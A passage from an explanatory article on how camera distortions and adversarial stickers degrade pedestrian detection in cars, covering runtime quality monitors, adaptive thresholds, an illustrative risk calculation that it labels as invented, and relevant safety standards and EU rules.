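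mAP can hide such local damage too. Aher suggests that dirt on the lens may hardly lower it unless the dirt covers labelled objects.

### Warning before the detector fails

Because no test can cover every condition, some researchers add a monitor that judges each picture while the car is driving. Aher trained a small network to estimate the severity of the 12 distortions from a single picture and combined the estimates into a health score:

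$$H=\prod_{i=1}^{12}(1-s_i)^{w_i}$$

Here *sᵢ* is the estimated severity of distortion *i*, from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* is its risk weight. Multiplying the terms means one serious fault can lower the whole score. At severity 0.5, dirt on the lens lowers the score to 0.28 and compression lowers it to 0.59. Aher chose the weights by reasoning about which faults can hide important objects, not by using accident data.

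The monitor warns when the health score falls below 0.8. The lead time in the table is the difference in severity between the first warning and the detector's failure. The last column gives the correlation between the health score and mAP.

| Distortion | Risk weight | Lead time | Correlation with mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | 1.84 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Glare | 1.65 | no failure | 0.89 |
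| Motion blur | 1.54 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Defocus blur | 1.54 | no failure | −0.91 |
| Fog | 1.30 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Low light | 1.30 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Snow | 1.20 | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| Rain | 1.10 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Sensor noise | 1.05 | no failure | 0.73 |
| Exposure shift | 0.95 | no failure | 0.90 |
| Darkened corners | 0.77 | no failure | 0.75 |
| Compression | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

The monitor warned before all seven kinds of failure, by 0.47 on average. The detector's own confidence had a correlation of 0.90 with mAP but gave no warning in time. Aher reports a correlation of 0.95 for the health score on the distortions that caused failures, which is the median of the seven values in the table. Their mean is 0.83.

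Some of the early warnings came too early to be useful. The lead time of 0.9 for compression means the monitor warned at a severity of 0.1 or less, where the formula gives a score of at least 0.92 and no warning is due. The monitor also warned about all five distortions that never caused a failure. A monitor that reacted to any visible change would also have a long lead time, so lead time means little without the rate of false warnings.

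Aher's network identified the weather in real photographs of fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84%. This test did not measure whether the network's score predicts failures on real roads.

### Recognising a damaged picture

False warnings are easier to judge in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026). The paper's monitor uses a detector's internal features and learns to group pictures by distortion instead of content. It scores each picture by how far its features are from the average for clean pictures.

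With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean COCO pictures, the YOLOv10 version missed 26% of distorted pictures at severity level 1 and 9% at level 5. That false-alarm rate is high for a car. At 30 frames per second, a camera takes 108,000 frames an hour, and the monitor would wrongly flag about 5,400 of them. The car would have to combine many frames before reacting, which would delay its response. Combining frames also helps less if the same harmless feature of a scene triggers the monitor repeatedly.

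The monitor was much better at detecting some distortions than others. For noise, blur and JPEG compression from ImageNet-C, its area under the curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) was above 0.99 even at the mildest level. For spatter, which imitates drops on the lens, it was 0.55 at level 1 and 0.61 at level 2. A score for the whole picture apparently works poorly when the damage covers only small parts of it, but such damage can still hide a pedestrian.

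Real weather was harder than most simulated damage. Across three driving data sets, the AUC for heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog ranged from 0.64 to 0.91. Adding simulated weather to the training data raised that range to 0.72–0.97.

Becker and colleagues tested whether recognisable damage also harms detection by comparing the monitor's AUC with YOLOv10's loss of mAP for 24 distortions at five levels. The rank correlation was 0.85, so more recognisable distortions usually did more harm. The linear correlation was only 0.41. Once the monitor recognises a distortion perfectly, the AUC cannot rise, but the loss of mAP can still be small or large. The researchers therefore describe the score as a warning that the picture is unusual, not as a calibrated prediction of failure.

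### Predicting missed people

A detector also misses people in ordinary pictures, for example because they are small or partly hidden. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained a monitor on the failures themselves. They ran the detector YOLOv8l on COCO pictures with people and labelled each picture "safe" if the detector found everyone and "unsafe" if it missed anyone. The monitor learned to predict this label by comparing the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network.

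The threshold was set so that the monitor wrongly rejected 5% of the safe pictures. In the pictures it accepted, the detector had found 84.5% of the people, compared with 64.3% across all pictures. Three standard monitors that look for unfamiliar pictures raised the figure only to 65.1–65.5%, presumably because most misses occurred in familiar pictures.

The improvement was much smaller in bad weather. With the same threshold, the share of people detected in photographs of rain, snow and fog rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, which still left more than a quarter of the people in the accepted pictures undetected.

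The monitor achieves these gains by rejecting pictures, not by detecting more people. A photo archive can set rejected pictures aside for human review, but a moving car must respond immediately, such as by slowing down or relying on other sensors, which may have trouble in the same weather.

### More cautious detection in poor pictures

Kees and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tested a way to keep using the camera when the picture is poor. They call the system "fail-degraded", meaning that it continues with reduced performance after a fault instead of shutting down. When the picture is unusual, the system lowers its confidence threshold, so it misses fewer pedestrians but raises more false alarms.

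The system first measures 12 properties of the picture, including brightness, contrast and sharpness. A small network called a normalising flow then estimates how common that combination is among the training pictures. The result is a number *L*, which is higher for more familiar pictures, and the confidence threshold follows from it:

$$\text{threshold}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\big(0.15\,(L-33)\big),\quad\text{at most }0.7$$

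At *L* = 23 the threshold is about 0.05, so even very doubtful detections count. It rises to 0.5 at *L* = 33 and stays at 0.7 from about *L* = 36 upwards.

They tested two detectors on pedestrians in BDD100K. The table gives averages per picture.

| Detector | Measure | Fixed threshold of 0.7 | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | Pedestrians found | 42.8% | 47.4% |
| YOLOv11 | Detections that were right | 99.6% | 98.4% |
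| DETR | Pedestrians found | 60.5% | 62.7% |
| DETR | Detections that were right | 36.6% | 34.9% |

With the adaptive threshold, YOLOv11 found more pedestrians in 377 pictures and lost precision in only 25. But it still missed more than half of the pedestrians, and its average miss rate fell by only about a twelfth.

Part of the gain may come from lowering the threshold for ordinary pictures rather than from adapting it to picture quality. The value 33 is roughly the median of *L* for the training pictures, so more than half of ordinary pictures get a threshold below 0.7. A detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 might have found as many pedestrians with similar precision, but 0.7 was the only fixed threshold in the comparison.

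A lower threshold also helps only if the detector has produced at least a low-confidence box around the pedestrian. If dirt hides the person completely, there may be no box. Kees and colleagues point out that their quality measure covers the whole picture and that local quality may matter more for pedestrians. In the extreme case of a useless picture, they write, the system would report pedestrians all the time and the car would never move.

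### An illustrative ranking by risk

A ranking by danger has to combine how often a distortion occurs, how many more pedestrians it makes the car miss, and how bad the consequences are:

$$R=f\cdot\Delta m\cdot c$$

Here *f* is the share of pedestrian encounters in which the distortion is present, Δ*m* is the number of additional misses per 100 pedestrians, and *c* is a weight for the consequences, with 1 as the standard case. **All the numbers in this table are invented** to show how the calculation works.

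| Distortion | Share of encounters | Additional misses per 100 | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness, with its noise | 20% | 5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Dirt on the lens | 2% | 15 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Rain | 10% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Motion blur | 5% | 4 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Dense fog | 0.5% | 30 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Mild compression | 100% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Broken data cable | 0.001% | 100 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

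With these numbers, dense fog, when it occurs, makes the car miss 300 times as many pedestrians as mild compression does, but its total risk is only one and a half times as high. The ranking also depends on location. On a foggy coast, where fog might be present in 2% of encounters, its risk would be 0.60 and it would move to second place.

Misses should be counted per encounter, not per frame. Suppose a distortion makes the detector miss a pedestrian in 30% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in ten consecutive frames is about 6 in a million. If the cause is a patch of dirt that covers the person in all ten frames, the chance stays near 30%. Published mAP losses treat the two cases alike, so they understate the danger of lasting faults such as dirt relative to brief ones such as motion blur.

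The formula also treats distortions separately, although darkness, rain and motion blur often occur together. Long exposures at night increase motion blur, and wet roads add reflections. Developers would need to test the common combinations and give each its own row with the measured miss rate.

### Attacks and shared faults

The calculation breaks down for deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses how often they happen. If stickers that hide a stop sign are on one sign in ten million, their *f* is so small that they rank last in any such table, even if they always work. But someone who wants to cause a crash at one junction can put a sticker there, and *f* becomes 1 for every car that passes.

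Attackers also respond to defences, which weather does not. If a developer fixes the most effective attack, they can switch to the next one. Average success rates are therefore a weak guide. Most sign-hiding attacks failed on commercial cars, but two combinations worked in every run, and someone submitting a morphed passport photograph can likewise pick the morphing program that detectors handle worst. A more suitable measure is the harm from the worst attack that a plausible attacker could afford:

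$$R_{\text{attack}}=\max_{a\in A}\;\Delta m_a\cdot c_a$$

where *A* is the set of affordable attacks. The difficulty moves to deciding what belongs in *A*, and a newly discovered attack can raise the result overnight.

A fault that affects all cameras at once can be far more likely to blind a car than separate camera failures. If each of four cameras fails independently 1% of the time, all four fail together once in 100 million cases (0.01⁴). Suppose a faulty software update also has a one in 100,000 chance of disabling all four. This shared fault is a thousand times as likely to blind the car as four separate failures, although it hardly changes the failure rate of any single camera.

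Dense fog and darkness affect all of a car's cameras at once, whereas dirt usually affects one lens, and another camera can often make up for it. The consequence weight would have to reflect this difference. A bad update can also reach every car of a model on the same day, before anyone has noticed the fault.

### What standards and rules ask for

Several standards cover parts of this problem. One of them, IEEE 2020 (the number is not a year), sets out ways to measure the image quality of car cameras, including noise, flare, flicker and dynamic range. This makes cameras easier to compare, but a camera's score is not enough to predict how many pedestrians a particular detector will miss.

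ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector that fails in low sun. Manufacturers following it look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and test for conditions they had not thought of. ISO 26262 covers broken parts, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. A dirty lens, a broken sensor and a sticker on a sign can all cause a detector to miss a pedestrian or sign, but they may end up in three separate safety analyses.

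ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for safety requirements for the AI component, suitable training and test data, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitoring after release. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that accuracy on a test set cannot by itself meet the strictest level of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. They say the system also needs a way to detect and control unsafe behaviour while it runs.

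Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it updates those rules.

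None of these documents sets a numerical limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss in fog, in the dark or through a dirty lens. Manufacturers must propose and justify such limits themselves.
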